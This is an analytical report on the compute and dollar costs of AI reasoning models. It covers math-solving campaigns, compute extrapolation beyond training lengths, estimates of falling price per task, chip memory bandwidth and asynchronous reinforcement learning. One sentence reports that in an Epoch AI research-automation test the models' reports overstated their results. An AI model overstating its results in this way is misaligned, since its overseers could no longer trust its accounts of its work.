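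In October, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts, which form 372 groups of related results. The results came from giving an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI estimated that the average result took as much compute as three hours of using ChatGPT Pro, its premium service.

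That estimate did not include a dollar figure, but *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) provides rates for converting it. Researchers used chatbots to settle an open question about AdaBoost, a standard machine-learning algorithm. They estimated the cost of 131 responses by assuming 30 tokens per second of thinking time and $180 per million tokens. The total was $1,246 for 64 hours of thinking, not counting some later work. At the same rates, three hours would cost about $58.

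Such figures leave out the failures. The software developer Willison (2026) observed in August that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent money on without solving them. The October figures allow a rough correction, since they show that the model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. If the failures used as much compute as the successes, each result took almost 11 times the average compute per problem, or about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro. At the AdaBoost rates, that would cost about $630. The failures may have taken longer, since the model can stop once it finds a proof.

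Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, estimated the compute behind several recent solutions from what the companies had disclosed.

| Work | Number of problems | Average compute in FLOPs | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a solution | 9 | 2.7 × 10^19 | $110 |
| Writing it in Lean | 49 | 2.3 × 10^20 | $940 |
| Finding a solution for Navier–Stokes | 1 | 6.5 × 10^23 | $2.7 million |

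Writing a proof in Lean took more than eight times as much compute as finding it. A perfectly reliable check can therefore take a lot of compute, although developers only need it for solutions that look promising. These compute figures are averages over successful attempts only, and they are very uncertain.

Even so, the model costs little compared with a human. Binder assumes that solving one of these problems would take a mathematician at least as long as producing an average research paper, or about four and a half months of full-time work. On that assumption, the model would still be far cheaper than the mathematician if its cost were 11 times higher to cover the failures.

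The exception is the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) also puts the compute cost of OpenAI's solution at millions of dollars. Binder's estimate is about 24,000 times the average for the other problems, and slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of R1's reinforcement learning. A few very hard problems can evidently require as much inference compute as a whole training stage.

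The benefit of further attempts depends on how much the model's chance of success varied across the 4,000 problems. If it had a 9% chance on every problem, about 24 attempts at each would solve 90% of them. But the problems surely differ a lot. The model may have been likely to solve a few hundred and had almost no chance on the rest, in which case 24 attempts would add little. OpenAI could find out by repeating the campaign on the problems that the model failed to solve.

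### Where experiments are the checker

Search has been less successful where testing an idea is expensive. In October 2026, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method for language models as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their reports also overstated the results, as Epoch AI describes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

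This was only one task, and the models may simply have lacked good ideas. But search also costs much more here than in mathematics, because the only way to find out whether a new training method works is to train a model with it, and the result is noisy. If one idea in a hundred works and each test costs $100, a 90% chance of success takes about $23,000, plus the cost of repeating tests to weed out ideas that only seemed to work. Choosing better ideas to test would save much more than generating ideas faster.

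### Reasoning for longer than in training

Early reasoning models stopped improving once they had thought for about as long as they had in training. If the longest attempts in training were 100,000 tokens, letting the model use a million tokens afterward didn't help. *e3*, a study of how models explore while they reason, found that most reasoning models of 2025 had this limit. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) argues that newer models have begun to overcome it, and calls this "compute extrapolation".

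Tillman measures it from a threshold N, chosen so that tasks using more than N FLOPs each account for at most 1% of all training compute. A few unusually long attempts in training then make no difference. Two numbers describe what happens beyond N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the actual gain with the gain that the trend below N would predict:

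slope = (actual score − score at N) / (predicted score − score at N).

Suppose a model scores 50% at N and had been gaining 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. The trend predicts 60% at ten times N. If the model scores 55%, its slope is 0.5. If it scores 58% at a hundred times N, where the trend predicts 70%, its slope there is 0.4.

Several methods aim to extend reasoning in this way. *e3* trains a model to chain together proposing, checking and revising, and to test several hypotheses before it settles on an answer. *Reasoning Cache* replaces one continuous chain of thought with repeated rounds that rely on the model's ability to summarize. Its models kept improving when they reasoned for about ten times the length of their training attempts. Tillman expects further progress from better handling of long contexts and from teams of agents. The effect should be strongest in fields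 such as mathematics and computer security, where a model can tell whether it is getting closer to a solution.

If compute extrapolation works well, it weakens one of the main arguments that reinforcement learning is structurally inefficient. Ord's concern was that longer tasks need longer training attempts, each of which still yields at most one bit of information. Training on attempts of 100,000 tokens yields up to a hundred times as much information per FLOP as training on attempts of 10 million tokens. If a model trained on the shorter attempts can still reason usefully for 10 million tokens, developers could use shorter tasks to teach the habits that long tasks require, and the information per FLOP wouldn't have to keep falling as tasks grew.

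It does not reduce the cost of an answer, however, and if the slope is below 1, the returns beyond N are even poorer than the logarithmic returns up to N. This is acceptable for an open problem that needs solving only once, but it is a much bigger drawback for work that millions of people want done every day, unless the price of tokens falls quickly.

It is also unclear how far current models can extrapolate, because developers don't publish how much compute their training attempts use. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by MIRI, an AI safety research institute, found that performance leveled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it examined. Models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget. Matching performance with a tenth of the training compute took about 25 times as much inference compute, and the best results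 required large amounts of both.

The Navier–Stokes solution may be an example of compute extrapolation. Training on a thousand tasks of that size would take 6.5 × 10^26 FLOPs, more than six times Epoch AI's 2025 lower bound of 10^26 for the largest training runs. The model therefore almost certainly used far more compute on this problem than on typical training tasks. But if OpenAI used most of that compute for many separate attempts, the solution came more from broad search than from the model continuing to make progress for longer than it ever did in training.

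## How fast does the cost of a given capability fall?

The price of matching last year's best AI results falls severalfold each year, but the price of getting this year's best results keeps rising because newer models take on harder tasks and write more tokens to solve them. If the hardest tasks that models can do required ten times as many tokens each year, and the price of a token fell fivefold, the price of doing those tasks would double each year.

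| Year | Tokens for the newest frontier task | Price per million tokens | Cost of the newest frontier task | Cost of the task from year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| 1 | 10 million | $2 | $20 | $2 |
| 2 | 100 million | $0.40 | $40 | $0.40 |

The cost at the frontier doubles every year, while the original task costs a fifth of what it did the year before. If reasoning models are inefficient because they are at an early stage, their costs should fall as they do in the last column. The rising frontier cost still matters to anyone who wants the newest capability now.

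*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year, while the price of running the record-holding model on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. Developers' training costs are also rising 3.5-fold per year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold per year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though that total depends on the number of customers as well as the cost per task.

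### The price of a fixed score

Gundlach and colleagues multiplied archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, as recorded by Epoch AI. This gives the price of running the whole benchmark, so a model with cheap tokens can still count as expensive if its answers are very long. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

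For the main estimate, the team dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. They then fitted

log(price) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × time,

where logit(score) is the logarithm of score / (1 − score). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β2 shows how fast the price changes when the score stays the same. For GPQA Diamond it is about −1.67 per year, and e^1.67 is 5.3, so the price falls 5.3-fold.

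Part of such a fall may come from shrinking profit margins. To remove this effect, the team repeated the analysis with only open-weight models. Anyone can run them, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Finally, the team divided the remaining fall by about 1.4 per year to account for cheaper chips.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, all models (90% interval) | Yearly fall, open models (90% interval) | Open models, without chip gains |
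|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 3.2× |
| Mock AIME | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7–32.2) | too few models | – |

The team used the last column to estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the cost of inference about threefold per year. They define algorithms broadly, including better training data and distillation.

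The intervals are wide, and for software engineering the data are even compatible with a price increase. The estimates also depend on the choice of models. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open models instead of only those on the price frontier, the yearly fall on GPQA Diamond shrank from 4.6-fold to 1.2-fold, which is less than the gain from chips alone. They suggest that developers built many of the other models for different purposes, such as fast responses. A customer can ignore those models, so the frontier is a reasonable measure of the best available deal, but it also favors models that happen to do especially well on the chosen benchmark.

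The rate differs by level of performance. Prices fell 31-fold per year in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold per year in the lowest.

Some of the progress in scores came from spending more. Among models on the price frontier, the GPQA Diamond score rose by 1.30 per year on the logit scale, but by only 0.68 at a constant price, so about half of the progress accompanied higher inference spending. On the mock AIME, holding price constant lowered the rate much less, from 2.6 to 2.2.

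### Fewer tokens at a higher price

A task can become cheaper even as the price per token rises. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached that score with about 5 million. Denain of Epoch AI, who used this example in reply to Ord, estimates that the cost fell roughly threefold after accounting for token prices.

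The number of tokens fell 8.6-fold and the cost only threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much. An index of token prices would have shown a price increase. A threefold fall in eight months corresponds to 3^(12/8), or about fivefold per year. This rate comes from a single comparison between two models, but it is at the lower end of the 5- to 10-fold yearly fall that Denain considers typical.

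Denain gives several reasons for such savings. Better training lets smaller models match older large ones, and developers have taught models to reason more concisely. Anthropic, for instance, made Claude's reasoning much shorter between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Each token also takes less work to produce because of methods such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them together.

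This fall in cost weakens Ord's argument that the cost of long reasoning is a lasting burden. If a job costs $50,000 when a model can first do it, two years later it costs $500 if prices fall tenfold a year, or $2,000 if they fall fivefold. Users who always need the newest capability will still pay the high initial price.

### Why the 2026 estimates disagree

Newer estimates of the decline range from less than twofold to 13-fold per year. At the high end, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It found that the cost had fallen 47% per quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold per year.

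*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a shorter version of that report, gives an extreme example. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, the small model GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold drop.

This decline slows over time. When a model first reaches a score, the price of that score falls at a rate of 75-fold per year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Prices also fall faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold per year) than for games (7- to 10-fold).

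Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline using 21,024 list prices and a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by a factor of about 1.7 per year, or about 40% (95% interval about 10% to 59%). This price didn't fall at all from January to July 2026.

These estimates measure different things. Roodman looks for the cheapest way to reach a score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that are poor value. Zhu also measures the price per token, so the index wouldn't reflect a saving like the one on FrontierMath. GPT-5.6 Luna came out only at the very end of Zhu's period. But even the lowest price at each capability level in Zhu's data fell more slowly than in Roodman's estimate, so the choice of models doesn't explain the whole difference.

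Zhu also looked at the price per completed task and couldn't establish a decline. That result is weak evidence against Roodman's because Zhu took the token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and applied them to all earlier months. The data also included only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's cost frontier.

The prices businesses actually pay show a third pattern. American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens in September, down 41% from $1.15 in March, according to data from the spending platform Ramp reported by Fortune (2026). But frontier models' share of usage also fell, from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. Some of the price drop may therefore come from businesses choosing weaker models rather than from a lower price for the same capability.

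Price per task is a more informative measure of reasoning models' compute cost than price per token, because the dispute is largely about how many tokens a task takes. This favors the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues and by Roodman over Zhu's, provided that equal benchmark scores mean equal capability.

### How much reasoning training was worth

Price trends combine many improvements, but in a 2025 analysis Epoch AI tried to isolate the value of reasoning training. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the GPQA Diamond scores of OpenAI's conventional models against their pretraining compute, then used the curve to estimate how much compute a conventional model would have needed to match o1. The estimate was about nine times the compute used for GPT-4o, o1's likely base model.

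Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute. If so, reinforcement learning was extremely efficient at first, which is consistent with the benefit of starting from a small base.

The factor of nine also includes the benefit of longer thinking, which users pay for separately. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the total factor was roughly ten. Epoch AI split this evenly between training and longer thinking, which would make each a factor of about three, since the two multiply. Estimates ranged from 1 to 100 across models and benchmarks, and about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

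The ninefold gain also came from a switch to a new kind of training. Developers can make that switch only once, so the gain doesn't imply a similar one every year.

### The dispute over catch-up rates

Estimates of progress in training have a similar range. A widely used estimate is that the pretraining compute needed for a given result falls about threefold per year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale and found somewhat faster progress, but broadly consistent with earlier work.

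Some analysts argue that followers catch up much faster. One analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 suggests that the training compute needed to reach an existing level of capability fell 16-fold per year, or about 60-fold if averaged differently. Critics object that the rates for individual capability levels ranged from about twofold to tens of thousands-fold, which makes any average unreliable. Later models may also have been trained more heavily for the benchmarks. And reasoning models can match an older score with less training compute by using more inference compute, so total compute falls by less than training compute does. The critics still accept that threefold per year is probably too low an estimate for followers.

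The dispute is partly about two different quantities. Catch-up progress is the reduction in compute needed to reproduce an existing result, while frontier progress is the reduction in compute needed to achieve something new. A follower can distill a stronger model, use published methods and concentrate on approaches known to work. A developer at the frontier has to find the solutions first, and this search is the part of reinforcement learning that critics consider inefficient.

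A steady yearly rate may be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the measured gains from better pretraining methods depend strongly on how much compute a developer uses. Since training budgets have grown about fourfold per year, the apparently steady progress in methods may partly come from scaling up. If reinforcement learning behaves the same way, a new training method could save a lot of compute in a frontier run but little in a small experiment, and savings could slow if compute growth slowed.

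### What the price figures can hide

Distillation affects the figures most directly. When a developer distills an expensive model into a small one, users pay less, but discovering the solutions still takes as much compute as before. The lower price therefore doesn't show that the next search will take less compute.

Denain adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that there is probably a minimum size below which a model can't handle general agent tasks. Developers therefore can't cut costs indefinitely by making models smaller.

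A small model may also match a larger one on some tests while remaining much weaker on others. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship from eleven weeks earlier. GPT-5.5 costs five times as much per token. Luna scored higher on 9 of 23 benchmarks and lower on the other 14. On a test of recalling details from long texts, it scored 41.3%, compared with 81.5% for GPT-5.5. The price of flagship performance therefore fell about fivefold for some uses, but Luna could not replace GPT-5.5 for others.

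Training for particular benchmarks makes this problem worse. Zhu checked the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale and flagged six as possibly contaminated, meaning models may have seen test material during training. Leaving out those six hardly changed the models' ranking, but under two of Zhu's three statistical methods, it roughly halved the part of the estimated price fall that came from rising capability. So a benchmark can rank models correctly and still exaggerate how much better the newer ones are.

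Profit margins can distort the price trend in both directions. When a company loses a temporary monopoly, the price falls even if its costs stay the same. Such monopolies may be short, because the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Once margins are thin, prices can't fall much further this way. A reader of Roodman and Bye's essay pointed out that investors may be covering losses on AI services, in which case prices understate costs. Zhu notes that growing private discounts would make actual prices fall faster than list prices.

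The price of a fixed score also leaves out tasks that no earlier model could do at any price. METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, explains in a review of such measures that the price would fully describe progress only if each new model cut the cost of every task by the same factor. METR cites a 2026 study in which McFadyen and colleagues attribute the gains between generations mainly to a wider range of tasks and greater reliability, and less to efficiency. Fixed-score prices therefore miss much of what developers get for their spending. New abilities are evidence against a low ceiling, even when the first solutions are expensive.

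### How long a factor of 10,000 would last

Ord estimated that raising a score from 20% to 80% on the AIME takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. If the cost of a given result falls by a factor f each year, the number of years needed to offset this is

log(10,000) / log(f).

| Yearly fall | What the rate describes | Years to offset 10,000× |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | price per token at constant capability | 18 |
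| 3× | algorithmic progress in inference | 8.4 |
| 4.7× | price of a score two years after models first reach it | 6.0 |
| 10× | price of a fixed score, upper end of the usual range | 4.0 |
| 13× | price of a fixed score, Epoch AI's 2026 average | 3.6 |

A developer could wait four years for an improvement, but eight years is a long time in a field that has had reasoning models only since 2024. These waiting times assume that the trend applies to reinforcement learning, but none of the rates in the table measures the compute needed for reinforcement learning.

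Cheaper inference lowers the cost of training, because the model has to write a huge number of attempts. But reinforcement learning depends mostly on output tokens, and Gundlach and colleagues found in an earlier analysis that their price fell only about half as fast as that of input tokens. Cheaper tokens also lower the cost of longer thinking. If training and inference costs both fall tenfold, reinforcement learning becomes more affordable but remains equally poor value compared with longer thinking. Only savings specific to reinforcement learning can close that gap.

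Annual efficiency gains also don't change how much the score rises with each tenfold increase in compute, which was 16.5 points on o1's training chart. At that rate, a threefold annual improvement in efficiency would add about 8 points per year on the same budget, and a tenfold improvement would add 16.5. If reinforcement learning compute also grew fivefold per year, which is Epoch AI's latest figure for frontier training compute as a whole, the threefold improvement would become a 15-fold annual increase in effective compute. That would add about 19 points per year, and the factor of 10,000 would take 3.4 years. Most of the improvement would then come from using more compute, which the developer would have to pay for.

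A steeper slope would shorten the wait more than a one-time saving. If new methods doubled the slope, the required increase would fall from 10,000-fold to 100-fold, and a threefold yearly improvement would offset that in 4.2 years. The recipe comparisons by Khatri and colleagues suggest such changes are possible, at least at smaller scales.

There is no record of how much reinforcement learning compute each year's best recipe needs to bring the same base model to the same score. Experiments such as those with error messages found savings of about fourfold, but each measured a single improvement rather than a yearly rate. A fourfold saving every year would offset a factor of 10,000 in less than seven years, while a single fourfold saving would leave a factor of 2,500.

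## How much of the cost comes from chips, and how fast are they improving?

Chips and the computing time to run them account for 54–62% of spending at the leading AI companies with available breakdowns, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Reasoning models make unusually poor use of these chips because they mostly generate text, and a chip can process thousands of input tokens in the time it takes to generate a few dozen for a single user.

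### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A chip has to fetch a model's parameters from memory before it can calculate with them. When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together, so one fetch serves thousands of tokens. When it writes, each token depends on the one before, so the chip fetches the parameters again for every token. It also reloads the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. Arithmetic therefore often limits the speed of reading, while memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves out of memory) limits the speed of writing (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*).

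A model with 100 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 100 GB and fits on a single Nvidia B200. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists this chip with 180 GB of memory, a bandwidth of 8 TB per second and 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which implies about 4,500 trillion at 8 bits. For each token it writes, the chip needs 12.5 milliseconds to fetch the parameters from memory and 0.044 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. It can therefore write at most 80 tokens per second for a single user, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. It reads a prompt of 8,000 tokens in about 0.4 seconds but needs 100 seconds to write 8,000 tokens.

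Providers reduce this waste by generating many answers at once, because one fetch of the parameters serves the whole batch. But each answer has its own stored context. The table uses an assumed size of 30 kilobytes per token for this context, close to what Epoch AI calculates for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

| Answers at once | Context per answer | Time per step | Tokens per second | Arithmetic units in use |
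|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 tokens | 12.5 ms | 80 | 0.4% |
| 64 | 10,000 tokens | 14.9 ms | 4,300 | 19% |
| 256 | 10,000 tokens | 22.1 ms | 11,600 | 51% |
| 26 | 100,000 tokens | 22.3 ms | 1,200 | 5% |

The memory is nearly full with either 256 contexts of 10,000 tokens or 26 of 100,000, so a token written with the longer context takes about ten times as much chip time. Long reasoning therefore costs more per token than short reasoning. Larger batches don't remove the problem, because bandwidth limits how fast the stored contexts can be read at any batch size (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026).

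Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* makes a similar calculation for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, adding simultaneous users increases output until there are about 870, when arithmetic becomes the limit. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, that happens at 130 users. Real systems fall short of these ideals. Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 test runs of a sister model and found that the chips reached 65% of peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of peak bandwidth, partly because of communication between chips.

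Software can recover some of this loss. Speculative decoding, which uses a small drafting model, roughly triples writing speed at a fixed batch size and raises total output 1.6- to 2-fold. Model design also helps. For example, Kimi K2.6 compresses its stored context, which takes more arithmetic but much less bandwidth.

### Why reinforcement learning uses chips poorly

Reinforcement learning has the same problem because the model has to write every attempt before learning from it. Writing accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic but takes most of the time. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) measured three production workloads at Moonshot, and *RollPacker* (2025) and *History Rhymes* (2025) report similar shares.

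| Workload | Writing attempts | Updating the model |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Qin and colleagues) | 87% | 10% |
| Moonlight (Qin and colleagues) | 84% | 14% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B (Qin and colleagues) | 63% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (*RollPacker*) | about 70% | 21–23% |
| A mathematics model (*History Rhymes*) | 91% | not given |

For Kimi K2, writing attempts takes a third as much arithmetic as updating the model but almost nine times as long. Each operation therefore takes about 26 times as long during writing as during updating, if every attempt goes into one update. The same calculation gives a factor of about 6 for Qwen2-VL-72B. This helps explain why R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took a much larger share of GPU-hours than of FLOPs. Writing's share of the time also grows as attempts get longer. In *History Rhymes*, it exceeded 95% once the limit on attempt length reached 32,000 tokens.

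Part of that time is spent waiting, because in ordinary, synchronous training the update can't start until the last attempt is finished, and attempts differ greatly in length. In *RollPacker*'s tests, three quarters of attempts ended within about 1,100 tokens, while the longest ran to 16,000.

Suppose the B200 from the earlier example generates 64 attempts, of which 60 end after 5,000 tokens and four continue to 50,000. The 60 short attempts finish in about 66 seconds. The last four take almost ten more minutes, during which the chip generates about 310 tokens per second instead of 4,900. This final stretch takes 90% of the total time but produces only 36% of the tokens. More chips would hardly help, because the tokens within each attempt still have to be generated one after another.

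In one training step measured in *History Rhymes*, the chip that finished first sat idle for about 76% of the writing phase, and *BubbleSpec* (2026) reports that idle time can exceed 60% of that phase. Discarding the longest attempts would reduce the idle time, but it would also bias training toward short reasoning and often remove the most useful reasoning.

Better scheduling can reduce the waiting without changing what the model learns from. Qin and colleagues noticed that attempts at the same problem tend to have similar lengths and repeat the same phrases. Their system uses one early attempt to predict which problems will take longest and starts those first. It also divides attempts into pieces that can move between chips and uses phrases from other attempts at the same problem as drafts for speculative decoding. On 256 GPUs, the system increased output by 44–104%.

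Developers can also use cheaper chip time. SemiAnalysis notes that training data doesn't have to be generated in the same data center where the model is updated, and that at least one developer generates it on chips that would otherwise sit idle when demand is low. GPU-hours may therefore overstate the extra cost of some of this work.

### Learning from outdated attempts

Asynchronous training removes most of the waiting by having some chips generate attempts while others update the model. The update begins once enough attempts are ready, and unfinished attempts go into a later update. The drawback is that the model learns from attempts by an older version of itself.

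The training program partly corrects for this. If the old version gave a token a probability of 20% and the current version gives it 30%, the program multiplies that token's advantage by 1.5. A limit on this factor keeps any one token from having too much influence.

*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the Chinese company Meituan. It keeps several versions of the model running at once, so that each attempt comes from a single version, and it limits how old a version can be. In tests, it made writing up to 8.2 times as fast and whole training runs up to 2.12 times as fast, with about the same learning progress as synchronous training. Whole runs speed up less because the other stages don't speed up as much. If writing takes 60% of a step, making it 8.2 times as fast makes the whole step only about 2.1 times as fast. Khatri and colleagues likewise found that asynchronous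 training mainly helped a model approach its ceiling faster.

Too much lag can ruin a training run. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), a model trained with a lag of one update kept a benchmark score near 0.30. With a lag of eight, it peaked near 0.34, then fell to about 0.14 by step 449. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found that the lag and the learning rate (the size of each update) together determine whether training collapses. In runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse. A setup can therefore look stable in a short test and still collapse in a longer one.

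Better correction methods tolerate more lag. With a lag of 16 updates, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the method in *GAC* (2026) averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training. Competing methods scored 4 to 5 points lower. The method also remained stable at a lag of 32, where plain GRPO collapsed.

Long tasks will make lag harder to control. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes the lag that builds up while the model writes an attempt from the lag while the finished attempt waits to be used in training. If the model is updated every 5 minutes, an attempt that takes 40 minutes to write and waits another 10 is ten versions old when training uses it. Better scheduling can shorten the wait, but an attempt that takes an agent a day will be far out of date unless the model is updated less often.

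Idle time is largely an early-stage inefficiency, since several teams have roughly doubled training speed by reducing it. But a developer whose chips are idle 60% of the time can train at most 2.5 times as fast by keeping them busy.

### How fast chips are improving

Some of Epoch AI's estimates of hardware trends measure how good each chip is, while others measure how much hardware companies have bought.

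| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per dollar | 1.49× (90% interval 1.36–1.66) | 2023–2025 |
| Arithmetic per watt, leading chips | about 1.3–1.4× | several chip generations |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | since 2024 |
| Total memory bandwidth shipped | 4.1× (90% interval 4.0–4.5) | since 2022 |

Arithmetic per watt is given as a range because the source is inconsistent. It reports growth of 40% per year but a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is equivalent to 29% per year.

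Epoch AI found that chip performance per dollar grew only 6% per year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets and adjust for numerical precision. Lower precision brought additional gains in the past, but common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so little gain remains.

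The cost of generating text depends more on memory than on peak arithmetic speed. AI chips use a fast, expensive type called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Ma and Patterson report that its price per unit of bandwidth rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, while the equivalent price for ordinary memory fell. According to Epoch AI, memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The rapid growth in total bandwidth therefore came from companies buying more memory, not from memory getting cheaper.

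Newer systems have nevertheless improved faster at inference than at arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that worldwide capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity per unit of computing power therefore rose about 1.8-fold. If that trend continued alongside the 49% gain in arithmetic per dollar, a dollar would buy about 2.6 times as much agent work each year. This estimate is rough because the two trends cover different periods.

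Nvidia states that its GB300 system can serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200 chip. That is the manufacturer's best case for one model at one required speed, but it shows how far results on a particular workload can differ from the general trend. Nvidia recently began shipping its next generation, Rubin. At the speed Ma and Patterson list for its new type of memory, Rubin's eight memory stacks would deliver about 16 TB per second, twice the B200's bandwidth.

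Some companies, including Cerebras and Groq, build chips specifically for inference. These two designed theirs to hold the whole model in very fast on-chip memory, but language models outgrew it, and both companies later added external memory. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes such systems as giving up total output for speed per user, so they may reduce waiting times more than they reduce the cost per token. They could also suit the end of a training batch, when the last few long attempts leave an ordinary GPU mostly unused.

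A more distant option is to stack flash memory the way HBM is stacked now. Ma and Patterson estimate that this would provide about ten times the capacity of HBM at similar bandwidth. Flash wears out when rewritten, so it could hold a model's parameters but not the context, which changes with every token. Reasoning models would benefit mainly because this would free more HBM for their long contexts.

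### What better chips can't change

Better chips lower the cost of each operation but don't change how much a model learns from it. At the slope of o1's training chart, a 49% annual increase in operations per dollar would add about 3 points a year on a constant budget, and a 2.6-fold annual increase would add about 7. Offsetting Ord's factor of 10,000 with chips alone would take 23 years at the lower rate and almost 10 at the higher one.

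The ceiling would also stay the same for a given model and training recipe. Cheaper compute lets developers afford larger models, larger batches and longer attempts, all of which raised the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. But those gains come from using more compute, not from learning more per operation.

Hardware can, however, change how reinforcement learning compares with other uses of compute. If better memory let chips generate text twice as fast and nothing else changed, a reinforcement learning run that spends 87% of its time generating text would finish about 1.8 times as fast. Pretraining generates no text and would not speed up, so the cost gap between the two would narrow. Reinforcement learning would not become cheaper relative to longer thinking, which would run twice as fast.

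### Whether memory or power will run short first

Memory is already scarce. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips bought over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and advanced logic to become a more serious constraint over the next few years.

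Power has so far been easier to obtain, at least for the largest buyers. OpenAI tripled its data center power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. But chip purchases are growing faster than chip efficiency. If the computing capacity sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold per year and arithmetic per watt grows 1.3- to 1.4-fold, the power that new chips require grows 1.8- to 1.9-fold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the chips it tracks draw over 10 gigawatts in total, and data centers use roughly twice as much power as the chips inside them. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so companies have to secure power long before they know how many chips they can get.

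Memory will therefore probably remain the tighter limit through 2027, both on the number of chips and on how fast each one generates text. Power could become the tighter limit after that if memory makers expand their output and spending keeps growing, because the watts used per dollar of AI chips have stayed roughly flat.

Forecasts also conflict on whether bandwidth will keep up with arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson expect bandwidth to fall further behind, citing Nvidia GPUs whose arithmetic speed rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while bandwidth rose 17-fold. Epoch AI expects arithmetic to become the limit in the long run, because total bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold per year and total computing power 3.4-fold. Epoch AI's figures are more relevant here because they cover recent AI chips. The 80-fold rise is for 64-bit arithmetic, a far higher precision than language models use.

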